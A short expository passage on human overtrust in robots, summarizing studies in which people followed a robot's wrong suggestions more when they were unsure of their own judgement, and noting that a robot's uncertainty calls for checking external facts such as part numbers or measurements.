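People also rely on robots most when they are least sure of their own judgement. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, people sorted coloured cubes while the humanoid robot iCub looked towards one side as a suggestion. When the colours were hard to tell apart and the suggestion was wrong, people whose robot was usually right made more errors than people whose robot was right only half the time. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* found a similar pattern in a simulated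 threat-identification task. Participants who reversed their judgement after a robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 50%, compared with 67% for those who kept theirs.

A person can tell the robot which wrench they meant but may not know whether a worn cable will hold. If the robot can't tell either, its doubt is still a reason to stop, but the answer has to come from a part number, a measurement or someone else.
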